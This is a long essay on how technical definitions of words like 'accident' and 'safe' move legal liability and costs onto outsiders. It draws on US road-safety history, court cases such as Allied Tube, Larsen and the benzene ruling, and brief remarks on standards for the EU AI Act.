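# When a technical field redefines a shared word: who gains, who carries the risk, and whether AI safety terms are going the same way

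## How a technical definition comes to bind outsiders

A technical definition is the meaning that a field, a firm, a standards committee or a statute gives a word for its own purposes. The word's ordinary meaning is what a competent speaker with no training in the field understands by it. The two can differ without harm. In physics, a porter who stands still holding a suitcase does no "work" on it, but this does not affect the porter's wages. The difference can cause harm when outsiders also rely on the word, as they do with "accident", "safe", "autonomous" or "open source", and a legal duty or a payment depends on the technical meaning. Someone who has never heard of the committee behind a definition may then find that their injury does not count as one. Americans argued over this in the 1920s, when cars began to kill large numbers of people, and AI companies and their regulators are arguing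 over it now as they settle what counts as an "incident".

Some redefinitions change what a word covers while keeping the approval or blame it carries. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson described them in "Persuasive Definitions", a 1938 essay in the journal *Mind*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. In his example, which ICAR's *Definition (4)* retells, two people discuss a mutual friend. One lists the gaps in the friend's education and literary knowledge and concludes that he lacks culture. The other points to his imagination, sensitivity and originality, and replies that he has far deeper culture than many others. The two need not disagree about any fact. The second speaker has moved the praise in "culture" from schooling to imagination, and a listener who accepts the change will think better of the man.

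Stevenson added that people do this "consciously or unconsciously", so a definition can be persuasive even if no one meant to mislead. For instance, standards committees that define "safe" as free from intolerable risk may only want something they can measure, but people still find the word reassuring.

### Four routes into law

A trade association cannot legislate, but its definitions bind outsiders when a legislature, regulator, insurer, or judge with power over them adopts the wording.

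The most direct route is incorporation by reference, in which a law adopts a privately written standard by naming it, without reprinting it. According to the Congressional Research Service, US federal policy generally encourages agencies to use private standards rather than write their own, and a state that adopts a private electrical code this way makes it a legal requirement for buildings there. Adopted texts can also affect payments. The American Medical Association wrote a list of medical procedures with a code number for each, and the federal agency that runs Medicare adopted it for physicians' reimbursement forms. The Red Book, a commercial compendium of used-car valuations, came to set minimum insurance payouts for cars because state law referred to it. Other adopted standards are only guidance and create no duty.

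When a standard becomes law, the public may not be free to copy the rules it must obey. Standards bodies fund their work partly by selling copies, and several have sued people who posted adopted standards online. Many offer some free online version, and federal regulations require that interested parties have reasonable access. American courts disagree on whether a standard keeps its copyright once it becomes law, though recent rulings have mostly gone against the standards bodies. In April 2026 a federal appeals court let the company UpCodes keep building codes on its site during a lawsuit, as Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026) reported. The American National Standards Institute, or ANSI (2026), expressed "serious concerns" about the ruling because revenue from sales and licences pays for keeping the standards up to date.

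The European Union relies on a presumption instead. Since 1985 EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which private standards organisations draft at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it complies with the matching law. A manufacturer may prove compliance another way, but must then make the whole argument alone, which few will want to do. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it requests the standards, sends observers to the meetings and reviews the result, but has no power to interfere in technical content that meets the legal requirements. The first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act, on quality management, became applicable on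 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Contracts and insurance policies can also bind outsiders to a technical definition, with no government involved. The National Electrical Code is a clear American example. Its wording affects homeowners who have never dealt with its publisher, the private National Fire Protection Association. The US Supreme Court noted in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) that many insurers would refuse to cover a building that did not conform to the code, testing laboratories would not normally certify a product that fell outside it, and many contractors and inspectors would not use such a product.

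Private standards are also used in court as evidence of reasonable care. A negligence plaintiff must show that the defendant was less careful than the circumstances demanded, and the defendant will often answer that everyone in the business does the same. The classic American reply to that defence is *The T. J. Hooper*. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. Other tows on the route had taken shelter, at least partly because their masters had heard the forecast by radio. The two tugs missed the forecast because the only receivers aboard, which belonged to the crews and were "partly a toy", did not work. Judge Learned Hand (1932) upheld the ruling that the tugs were unseaworthy.

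Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, an abridgement for economics students, includes the passage that made the case famous. In it, Hand granted that common practice is usually prudent, but he wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and can never set its own test: "Courts must in the end say what is required". Hand did not strictly need to overrule a uniform practice, because tug owners had no settled custom about radios. One line supplied them, and the rest left it to their crews. Later judges have quoted his broad statement anyway. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* lists an Ohio appeals court that did so in 1999, in litigation over a train derailment.

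Negligence is therefore probably the weakest route for a private definition. Compliance helps the defendant, but the injured person can still argue that the whole industry's standard was too low. Under the EU's presumption or an incorporated code, that argument has to go to the people who wrote the rule. (Some recent AI laws go further and hold a company to safety definitions it wrote itself.)

### Who writes the standard

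*Allied Tube* also shows how a private standard can go wrong. Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors, and in 1980 nearly all of it was steel. Indian Head had begun to sell a plastic version and asked the Fire Protection Association to approve it in the 1981 edition of the Code. The decision would matter in most states. Allied's own lawyer later told the US Supreme Court that 26 states had adopted the Code word for word and 19 more had adopted it with amendments.

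One of the Association's expert panels approved the plastic conduit, so the proposal needed only a simple majority vote at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, planned with other steel interests to pack that meeting. They recruited 230 new members. Allied alone recruited 155 of them, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold nothing electrical, and a sales director's wife. The steel group spent over $100,000 on fees and attendance. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke in the debate. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390; without the recruits' votes, it would have passed by 390 to 164. The Association's board rejected an appeal because it found that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them.

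Indian Head sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied claimed immunity under a doctrine that protects companies that jointly lobby government. It argued that campaigning to influence the Code amounted to lobbying legislatures, since they adopted the Code almost automatically. Seven justices disagreed, holding that a private association whose members have money at stake is not a legislature, however often legislatures copy its work. They held that an economically interested party that exercises decision-making authority over such a standard has no immunity for the harm the standard does "of its own force in the marketplace". The two dissenters thought the case for immunity was even stronger than in the precedent that had created the doctrine.

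The jury found that Allied acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, and there was scientific evidence at the time that burning conduit might give off toxic fumes in high-rise fires. The Association did not admit plastic conduit for all buildings until the 1987 Code. The case also shows that a company that captures a standard may be liable for only the smaller part of the damage. Allied had to compensate for sales lost to the stigma of exclusion, but not for sales lost because governments had written the exclusion into law, although Allied itself said that most of the effect came from those laws.

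There are now similar complaints about the European AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, told the European Ombudsman that "a few large companies" dominate the drafting, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. The Commission had already told the group that it held no documents showing them. This does not prove that companies have captured the process, but it means outsiders cannot check whether they have. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to give smaller companies more representation in standard-setting generally. The following month, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about the AI standards in particular (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

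### Which meaning a court applies

If a statute defines a word, judges normally apply that definition, even if it sounds odd. Cases are harder when the legislature leaves a word undefined. In 1883 Congress put a 10% duty on imported vegetables and let fruit in free. The Nix family, who imported tomatoes from the West Indies in the spring of 1886, paid the duty under protest and sued the customs collector in New York to get it back. *It's a Vegetable, Goddamn It!* (*Cabinet* magazine, 2006) reprints the record of the case. The family's lawyer read dictionary definitions aloud and called two witnesses, each with 30 years in the produce trade, who testified that "fruit" and "vegetables" had no special meaning in commerce.

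That testimony settled which meaning applied. In *Nix v. Hedden*, Justice Gray reasoned that without proof of a special trade meaning, the words "must receive their ordinary meaning". A tomato is botanically a fruit, but people who buy and sell food call it a vegetable, and they eat it with the main course, not as dessert. Ordinary meaning is therefore the default. A trade meaning can replace it if someone proves that the trade uses the word that way, but the scientific meaning gets no special priority. Ordinary meaning does not always favor the private party, and in this case the importers lost their refund because of it.

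Advertising law also starts from the audience. The US Federal Trade Commission and many American courts apply a reasonable-consumer test, which asks whether a claim is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. Using a term as engineers define it is not a defence in itself, because a technically accurate term can still deceive consumers in an advertisement. A company can therefore satisfy a regulator's definition and still lose an advertising case over the same word, unless federal law preempts the lawsuit. The test's weakness is that somebody has to estimate what reasonable buyers understand, and judges do not always have a survey to consult.

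### What a narrower definition does to the bill

Suppose an industry's products cause 1,000 harmful events a year, with an average loss of $20,000 and a total loss of $20 million. The law makes companies pay for any event that meets the definition of an "incident". At first 400 events qualify, but then a committee rewrites the definition so that only 50 do.

| | 400 events qualify | 50 events qualify |
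|---|---|---|
| Companies pay | $8 million | $1 million |
| Injured people and their own insurers pay | $12 million | $19 million |
| Total loss | $20 million | $20 million |

If the definition governs liability, $7 million a year in losses shifts from the companies to the people they harm, and nobody is any safer. If it governs reporting but not liability, no money changes hands directly, but the published count falls by 87.5%, and readers of the statistics will think safety has greatly improved.

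The definition may have a larger effect later, by changing what companies choose to prevent. Consider a hypothetical precaution that costs $3 million a year and halves every kind of event. Under the wide definition, it saves the companies $4 million in payments, so they buy it, and the injured bear $6 million in losses. Under the narrow definition, it saves the companies only $500,000, so they don't buy it, and the injured bear $19 million. The precaution would have prevented $10 million in total losses. Real cases are less simple, because some of the savings may reach customers as lower prices and some victims will recover money by another legal route.

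There may also have been good reasons to exclude the 350 events, for example if the products did not cause them. Counting events requires a definition, and if two companies define "serious harm" differently, buyers and regulators cannot compare their figures. Companies also need fair notice, because it is hard to justify a fine for failing to report a "serious" event when nobody has defined "serious". Vague words do not reliably favour injured people either, since the party with more money for lawyers can argue over them for longer. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says the new AI standard turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". Even in *Allied Tube*, the justices accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the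 result.

Whether a given definition brings those benefits or mostly moves a loss onto someone else depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Who wrote the definition?
2. What does it leave out?
3. What legal consequence follows from it?
4. Who pays for what it leaves out?

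## "Accident": road collisions in the United States

Americans called street collisions "accidents" before the car industry had organised to influence public discussion of them. The *New York Times* ran a piece headed "Street Accidents" in 1915, and some of the industry's sharpest critics in the 1920s used the word too. The word changed little in those years, but people changed their minds about whom to blame for an accident, and the industry worked hard to persuade them. The main authority on this history is Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) reconstructs it from newspapers, trade journals and the speeches of the people involved.

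### How pedestrians came to share the blame

In 1910 most city people thought of a street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Children played there and adults crossed where they liked. Even many motorists accepted that a driver who went faster than a horse was solely responsible for any harm. The law mostly reflected this view. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles an hour, and as late as 1923 a safety expert complained that the average juror made the car owner pay whether or not the owner was at fault.

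Norton estimates that traffic killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times the toll of the previous decade. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Half of those pedestrians were under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, a radio documentary that features Norton. Cities held parades for the dead children and put up monuments to them.

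In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring speed governors that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and their allies paid for a large "vote no" campaign, and voters rejected the plan by about seven to one. But the petition had frightened the industry. Manufacturers, dealers and auto clubs, who by then called themselves "motordom", decided that they could not keep fighting one restriction at a time while most people still thought of cars as intruders. They had previously joined general safety campaigns, but from the mid-1920s they argued that anyone who got in the way of cars was misusing the street. Norton (2008), in *Fighting Traffic*, describes this as a struggle to define the "use and misuse" of streets.

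A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and the "jay walkers" in a 1911 Kansas City cartoon are yokels who wander about the pavement and block other pedestrians. By the mid-1920s, a jaywalker was someone who crossed the road in the wrong place or against a signal. The word kept its contempt but now applied to something nearly everybody did. This is a persuasive definition of the kind Stevenson described, although the word carried contempt rather than praise.

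The industry was not the first to use the word "jaywalker." Kansas City was arresting jaywalkers in 1912, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, and police elsewhere soon used the term for people who ignored their signals. Safety campaigners then spread it. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa suit shouted it at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. The National Safety Council printed it on leaflets in St. Louis in 1918, and in Grand Rapids in 1921 the local safety council had Boy Scouts hand out cards telling people they were jaywalking. Many people resented the term. The *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name" in 1915, and one Michigan couple collected about 15 of the Scouts' cards by crossing everywhere except the crosswalks.

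The motor organisations added money, statistics and access to newspapers:

- The Chicago Motor Club bought space in the *Chicago Tribune* from 1923 for a series of "Traffic Talks". The club claimed that the "reckless pedestrian" caused almost 90% of collisions between cars and people, and later set up its own department to collect and interpret accident figures. The city coroner, Oscar Wolff, replied that speeding cars were the cause.
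- The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, started an accident news service in 1924. Newspapers filled in the Chamber's blank forms, the Chamber decided where the fault lay, and it sent the papers its totals along with safety suggestions.
- The American Automobile Association supplied articles that the *Washington Star* printed under its own reporters' names. One of the Association's executives, M. O. Eldridge, became traffic director of Washington, D.C., in 1925 and wrote "jaywalker" into official use. By the late 1920s the Association also led the field in teaching road safety in schools.
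- The Automobile Club of Southern California paid for signs in Los Angeles that prohibited "jay walking" before the term appeared in the city's traffic code.

The Chamber's figures deserve little trust. Before the first completed forms had come back, George Graham, the manufacturer who ran the project, announced that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, noticed in November 1924 that it had become "the fashion" to blame 70 to 90% of accidents on jaywalking, and he suspected a smoke screen. Norton searched five big newspapers and found the word in 119 articles in all the years up to 1922, and in 124 in 1924 alone. The 1924 count is still small, but Norton takes it as a sign that many more articles blamed pedestrians without using the word.

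Los Angeles turned the new view into law. A traffic commission dominated by motor interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft an ordinance, which took effect in January 1925. It required downtown pedestrians to keep to crosswalks and obey signals or face a fine. Pedestrians had ignored earlier rules, and E. B. Lefferts of the auto club thought ridicule worked better than any other means. So the police at first made few arrests and instead blew whistles at offenders and let onlookers laugh. Within a year a reporter found that pedestrians were obeying the signals, and the ordinance became a model for the rest of the country.

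In most states at the time, a plaintiff who was even partly to blame for an injury could recover nothing, so a jury that accepted the new rules might award an injured jaywalker no money. *Street Rivals* does not follow jury awards through the decade, however, so it is hard to say how much of the loss shifted to pedestrians.

Norton has strong evidence of what the motor organisations wanted, because much of it comes from their own speeches and journals. His evidence is weaker on how far they caused the change. Other historians have argued that Americans simply preferred cars; Scott Bottles, writing about Los Angeles, concluded that "the public decided" to make driving easier. Lefferts himself admitted that it was not hard to persuade a "motor-minded" city to accept pedestrian control. Fear also made pedestrians give way. In Los Angeles they had a legal right to stop a car by raising a hand,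 but they didn't use it because nobody believed the cars would stop. I find it most plausible that cars would have taken over the busiest streets anyway and that the campaign mainly settled who was at fault when someone got hurt.

### Whether cars are meant to collide

For the next forty years, road safety in the United States mostly meant controlling how drivers and pedestrians behaved, and the design of the car received much less attention. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, which follows Norton's later work, calls the period from the 1920s to the 1960s the "Control" paradigm. Two lawsuits against General Motors then forced federal judges to decide whether a manufacturer owed anything to people whose cars had not caused the collision but had made their injuries worse.

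Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit it from the left. The side of the Chevrolet collapsed onto him and killed him. Its X-shaped frame lacked the steel side rails that some other cars had. His widow, Barbara Evans, sued for herself and their four children. She claimed that side rails would have protected him better, not that the frame had caused the collision. In the Seventh Circuit's *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), two of the three judges upheld the dismissal of her case before trial.

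The judges reasoned that a manufacturer must make a car fit for its intended purpose and free of hidden defects, and that this purpose "does not include its participation in collisions", even if the manufacturer can foresee them. They added that General Motors also knew some of its cars would end up in the water, but nobody thought it had to fit them with pontoons. In the earlier cases Evans relied on, a defective part such as a weak wheel or a sharp edge had itself caused the injury. The judges thought it was up to the legislature to require cars that were safe to crash in.

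Judge Kiley dissented. More than 45,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, and Kiley thought a manufacturer should give reasonable protection against foreseeable accidents that a careful buyer could not avoid. He thought Barbara Evans should have had the chance to prove her case, even though Congress might well set standards later. Kiley also pointed out that an advertisement for General Motors' 1959 Oldsmobile had promoted its steel side rails as added protection in a side impact.

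Two years later another federal appeals court agreed with Kiley. Erling Larsen had been driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision pushed the steering mechanism back into his head. He alleged that the solid steering shaft, which began less than three inches ahead of the front tyres, acted like a spear pointed at the driver. General Motors answered that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer to occupy in a collision.

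In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit agreed with General Motors that a car must be fit for its intended use, but rejected the company's view of that use as "much too narrow and unrealistic". People drive at speed on crowded roads, where some collisions are inevitable. The judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point involved in an accident that injures or kills someone. That frequency is also the best answer to the pontoon argument, since very few cars end up in a lake. The judges agreed that manufacturers did not have to build cars that were accident-proof or could float. They required only reasonable care to limit the harm from what they called the "second collision", when the occupant hits the inside of the car.

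General Motors had a fair point that the two sets of injuries would be hard to separate. The judges replied that juries already divided damages in other kinds of cases, and they limited the manufacturer's liability to the extra harm. Suppose a driver suffers $100,000 of injuries in a crash that would have caused $30,000 of injuries in a reasonably designed car. Under *Larsen*, the manufacturer owes $70,000 if the driver can prove negligence. Under *Evans*, it owes nothing, and the driver must recover the whole sum from whoever caused the crash or go uncompensated.

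General Motors also argued that safety standards should come from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. But under the Act, complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, so the judges treated federal standards as a minimum. They sent Larsen's case back to the lower court without deciding whether the Corvair's design was negligent.

Lawyers call the resulting duty "crashworthiness", or the second-collision or enhanced-injury doctrine. *Polk v. Ford Motor Company* (1976) defines it as liability for a design that makes injuries worse after an independent cause has led to the collision. Some courts resisted it at first. According to Haase's *Automobile Crashworthiness*, a federal judge predicted in 1972 that Maryland would follow *Larsen*, but a Maryland appeals court then expressly rejected it. Most courts eventually accepted the doctrine,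 including the Seventh Circuit, which had decided *Evans*. Its 1977 case *Huff v. White Motor Corp* concerned a truck driver who died of burns after his fuel tank ruptured in a crash. The court found that *Evans* was now "in a distinct minority" and overruled it.

Both cases depended on the meaning of "intended use", not "accident". General Motors had proposed the narrow meaning that the *Evans* majority adopted, and Barbara Evans lost her case because of it. The same court abandoned that definition eleven years later. The narrow meaning had an effect similar to that of the jaywalking campaign, because it kept attention on whoever had caused the collision and away from the vehicle.

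### The campaign against the word

Doubts about "accident" are much older than cars. People interested in public health recognised in the 1600s that unintended injuries were neither random nor unexpected, and legal scholars in the 1800s found the word useless as a technical term. The Washington Monthly noted that by the early 1970s many injury experts preferred "trauma", because "accident" made deaths sound like bad luck. William Haddon, the physician who ran the federal road-safety programme in its first years, wanted to study crashes the way epidemiologists study disease. Norton recalled in a 2016 WVXU radio interview, *When Cars Collide, Safety Advocates Say It's No 'Accident'*, that Haddon saw the word as the biggest obstacle to reducing deaths.

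The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, campaigned against the word "accident" in the 1990s. In 2001, the *British Medical Journal* told its contributors to stop using it. In 2016, the Associated Press, whose style guide many American newspapers follow, advised reporters to avoid it only when someone claims or has proved negligence. By then, Nevada, New York City and San Francisco had replaced "accident" with "crash" in laws or policies.

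Bereaved families gave the campaign much of its force. Amy Cohen, whose 12-year-old son died when a van hit him outside their home in 2013, co-founded Families for Safe Streets. She objected that "accident" implies nothing could have prevented such deaths.

Kevin Drum disagreed in Mother Jones' *"Crash" vs. "Accident" Doesn't Seem Like It Matters Very Much* (2015). Drum argued that an accident is simply something unintentional. Dropping the dinner plates is foreseeable, preventable and probably your fault, but it is still an accident. Drum also denied that the word had stopped anyone from asking questions, since police investigate collisions and assign fault, cities rebuild dangerous intersections, and legislatures pass drunk-driving laws. Drum allowed that the case against the word would be stronger if the country had a history of dismissing road deaths.

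Drum is right about the dictionary definition of "accident" and right that Americans were not indifferent to road deaths. Norton would agree on the second point, since *Four Paradigms* (2015) criticises historians who assume that Americans of the 1920s tolerated road deaths because they did not respond as later generations would. But an investigation can settle which road user made a mistake without examining the car or the road. Barbara Evans wanted a jury to consider the frame of a Chevrolet, and the judges refused to allow it. Her case rebuts Drum's claim that everyone was already asking the right questions, but it does not show that a different word would have led them to ask better ones.

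### Whether the word changes blame

Tara Goddard and three colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2019. Members of the team had already read 200 news reports of crashes, half involving pedestrians and half cyclists, and found that reporters often used "accident" and often wrote "a pedestrian was hit", with no driver in the sentence. For the experiment, the researchers wrote three versions of a story about a fatal crash and asked readers who was responsible. The first focused on the pedestrian and called the event an accident. The second called it a crash and made the driver the subject of the sentences. The third was like the second but, as Gizmodo reported, added a paragraph on rising pedestrian deaths along a fast road with few streetlights.

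According to a Rutgers University summary in *Research* (Hannigan, 2021), readers of the first version tended to blame the pedestrian, and readers of the second were much less likely to. Readers of the third put more of the blame on the road and gave more support to lower speed limits and changes in street design. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the word "accident", because the second version also changed the subject of the sentences and the description of the driver.

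In *Language Matters* (2025), von Schneidemesser and Caviola repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people, recruited to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Each person read one version of an invented article about a driver who killed a pedestrian, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the pedestrian, the driver and "other". The last column below is 100% minus the other two.

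| Version of the article | Pedestrian | Driver | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording, with *Unfall* ("accident") | 48.9% | 43.5% | 7.6% |
| Driver named, with *Kollision* ("collision") | 44.4% | 48.1% | 7.5% |
| Same, with facts about the road and other deaths | 33.2% | 54.8% | 12.0% |

The authors call the first shift substantial, but 4.5 percentage points is modest for so many changes. Besides replacing *Unfall*, they named the driver instead of only the car, used active verbs, and removed a German construction in which victims seem to injure themselves. Replacing the word alone probably had an even smaller effect. The much larger shift in the third version came mostly from adding information, such as that drivers had already killed five pedestrians that year, and from leaving out the claim that the driver had not seen the man. Readers of that version also showed more support for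 structural changes and less for campaigns that appeal to individual behaviour.

Von Schneidemesser and Caviola themselves mention a 1999 study by Girasek, which suggests that the English word "accident" may have less effect on whether people think an event was preventable than the official guidance assumes. Drum's doubts about the word therefore look reasonable, but the campaigners seem to be right that crash reports can shift blame. A reporter who wants to be fair would do more good by naming the driver and describing the road than by avoiding "accident".

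The word "accident" has even helped injured people. In *Fenton v. Thorley* (1903), a British workman had ruptured himself trying to turn a stuck wheel on a machine. A law of 1897 made employers compensate workers for "personal injury by accident", whether or not the employer was at fault. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim, reasoning that nothing accidental had happened because he had meant to turn the wheel and had turned it as hard as he could. The House of Lords reversed that decision. It read "accident" in its popular sense, as an unexpected and unintended mishap, so the workman was entitled to compensation.

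American factory owners had liked the word for the opposite reason. Norton told WVXU that when a machine injured a worker, calling it an accident was to the employer's legal advantage. Where workers had to prove that the employer was at fault, "accident" suggested that nobody was, whereas under the British law workers had to prove that there had been an accident in order to be paid.

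## "Safe": tolerable risk and the benzene ruling

Engineers who write safety standards define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so something they call safe may still cause harm. The definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51. It is joint guidance for committees that draft standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two worldwide federations of national standards bodies.

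The definition uses two other defined terms. Risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A tolerable risk is one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". A kitchen knife can therefore be safe even though knives cut many fingers, because most cuts are minor and hardly anyone would give up knives to avoid them. An electric heater that killed a few of its users every year probably would not be safe.

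ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and ISO 26262, a standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines it as "absence of unreasonable risk". These definitions set no numerical limit, so somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. Guide 51 does not require that person to ask the public. Drafters may consider society's values, cost, the product's purpose and the best balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. They may assess the risks themselves or leave that to the manufacturer. AI developers now similarly set risk thresholds for their own models.

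The Guide is stricter about how to reduce a risk. Designers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, so a carmaker could not ignore collisions as General Motors did in *Evans*. They must first try to design a hazard out, then guard against it, and only then warn about it, and they may not use a warning in place of a safer design.

The Guide also notes that the general public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and calls this "a misunderstanding". It advises against using "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives when they add no useful information, because readers are likely to take them as a promise that there is no risk. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", and "slip resistant" instead of "safe" for a floor covering. This is good advice, and technical definitions rarely come with a warning against using the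 defined word. But it is only a recommendation, and the Guide itself keeps the phrase "inherently safe design".

### The limit for benzene

An American dispute over benzene shows what can depend on the definition of "safe". Benzene is a colourless liquid that evaporates easily, and workers who breathe the vapour can develop fatal blood diseases. By 1976 American industry was producing about 11 billion pounds of it a year for fuels, solvents, detergents and pesticides.

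The recommended limit for benzene in workplace air fell repeatedly. Infante's *Benzene* lists one professional body's limits as 100 parts per million (ppm) in 1946, 50 in 1947, 35 in 1948 and 25 in 1957. In 1939, doctors had already reported poisonings below 25 ppm, and even below 10. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, concluded in 1948 that the only absolutely safe level was zero, but recommended "50 ppm or less". In 1969 ANSI, the private standards institute, set a limit of 10 ppm. The federal government made that limit law in 1971, under the new Occupational Safety and Health Act.

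Peter Infante was also the lead author of the study that started the fight over the next reduction. In 1977 he and his colleagues at the government's occupational health institute reported on two Ohio plants that made Pliofilm, a rubberised food wrap. Seven of the 748 workers they surveyed had died of leukaemia; the expected number was 1.4. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), then under Eula Bingham, a Carter appointee, responded with an emergency limit of 1 ppm (Public Health Watch, *The science on benzene keeps getting scarier. Industry remains in denial*, 2023). A federal appeals court blocked the emergency limit. OSHA then held hearings and issued a permanent rule with the same limit in February 1978.

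The Pliofilm deaths were strong evidence that benzene caused leukaemia, but weak evidence about its effects at 10 ppm. The researchers had put exposures at between zero and 15 ppm, partly because a 1946 state report had found one plant within "safe" limits, but the level regarded as safe at the time was 100 ppm. A 1948 survey of the other plant had measured well over 100 ppm, with peaks of up to 1,000 ppm in some areas. OSHA conceded that it could not tie the deaths to any particular exposure level.

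Only one study pointed to leukaemia at benzene exposures below 10 ppm. Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected, and all three workers had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not blame benzene, because all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and nobody in the more heavily exposed group had died of leukaemia.

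OSHA's policy was to assume that a substance known to cause cancer had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. It therefore did not think it needed better evidence. It estimated that the rule would require $266 million in capital spending, $187 million to $205 million in first-year operating costs and about $34 million a year after that. The rule would reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers.

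The Petroleum Institute and other industry groups sued, arguing that nobody had shown a leukaemia risk at 10 ppm and that a rule's benefits had to be roughly in line with its costs. One industry witness had calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is up to 15 deaths, or 1 worker in 2,000. The witness admitted that the estimate came from "a lousy set of data" and was only "slightly better than a guess".

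### What the justices took "safe" to mean

The appeals court struck down the permanent rule too, and in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) the US Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, and Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote on the separate ground that Congress had given OSHA too little guidance.

The Act defined a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". For toxic materials, it also required the Secretary of Labor to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health". OSHA relied on the second provision. Stevens began with the first, and reasoned that the government could not make a workplace safe unless it was unsafe to begin with. He wrote that "safe" is "not the equivalent of 'risk-free'". Driving a car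 and breathing city air both carry some risk, but few people would call either unsafe. A workplace is therefore unsafe only if it threatens workers with a "significant risk of harm", and OSHA had to find such a risk at 10 ppm before it could lower the limit.

Stevens presented this as the ordinary meaning of the word. Guide 51 later adopted a similar definition but insisted that the public had the word wrong. Neither cited a survey. Perhaps both were partly right, since people may call driving safe because they know the dangers and choose to do it anyway, yet still read "safe" on a label as a promise that there is no danger. A worker told that the factory air is safe is in much the same position as someone reading the label.

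The plurality had better evidence in the history of the Act. An early draft would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health. Senator Dominick asked how an employer in Florida could meet that standard when mosquitoes were biting the staff, and Congress changed "any" to "material". OSHA had also applied its own theory inconsistently. It required no regular monitoring or medical tests below 0.5 ppm, although its policy implied some risk at those levels, and it excluded 795,000 petrol station workers from the standard entirely.

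Stevens also put the burden on OSHA to prove that exposure at 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk. He allowed the agency to rely on reputable scientific opinion and to err on the side of protection, and said the test was not "a mathematical straitjacket". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person "might well consider the risk significant" if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.

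### The arithmetic of a threshold

The risks in Stevens' two examples differ by a factor of a million, and he did not say where between them a risk becomes significant. According to Infante, OSHA has since treated one extra case of cancer, or of similarly serious illness, per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as significant. When Infante wrote, OSHA had not decided how small a risk must be to count as insignificant.

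The expected number of deaths is the number of people exposed multiplied by each person's risk:

| Risk of death over a working life | Expected deaths among 100,000 workers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

If a workplace counts as unsafe only when the risk of death reaches 1 in 1,000, then a risk just below that counts as safe, even though nearly 100 of the 100,000 workers will die as a result. Each worker's 99.9% chance of escaping may sound safe in the everyday sense. Leukaemia can take more than 20 years to appear, and doctors usually cannot tell which cases benzene caused, so the families of those who die may never know that the cause was exposure classed as safe.

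When a limit on acceptable risk is a number, people can also push to raise it. *More lessons from early warnings* (2016), an article in the industrial hygiene magazine *The Synergist*, calls this danger "risk creep": if one death is acceptable, someone will ask about two, then 100.

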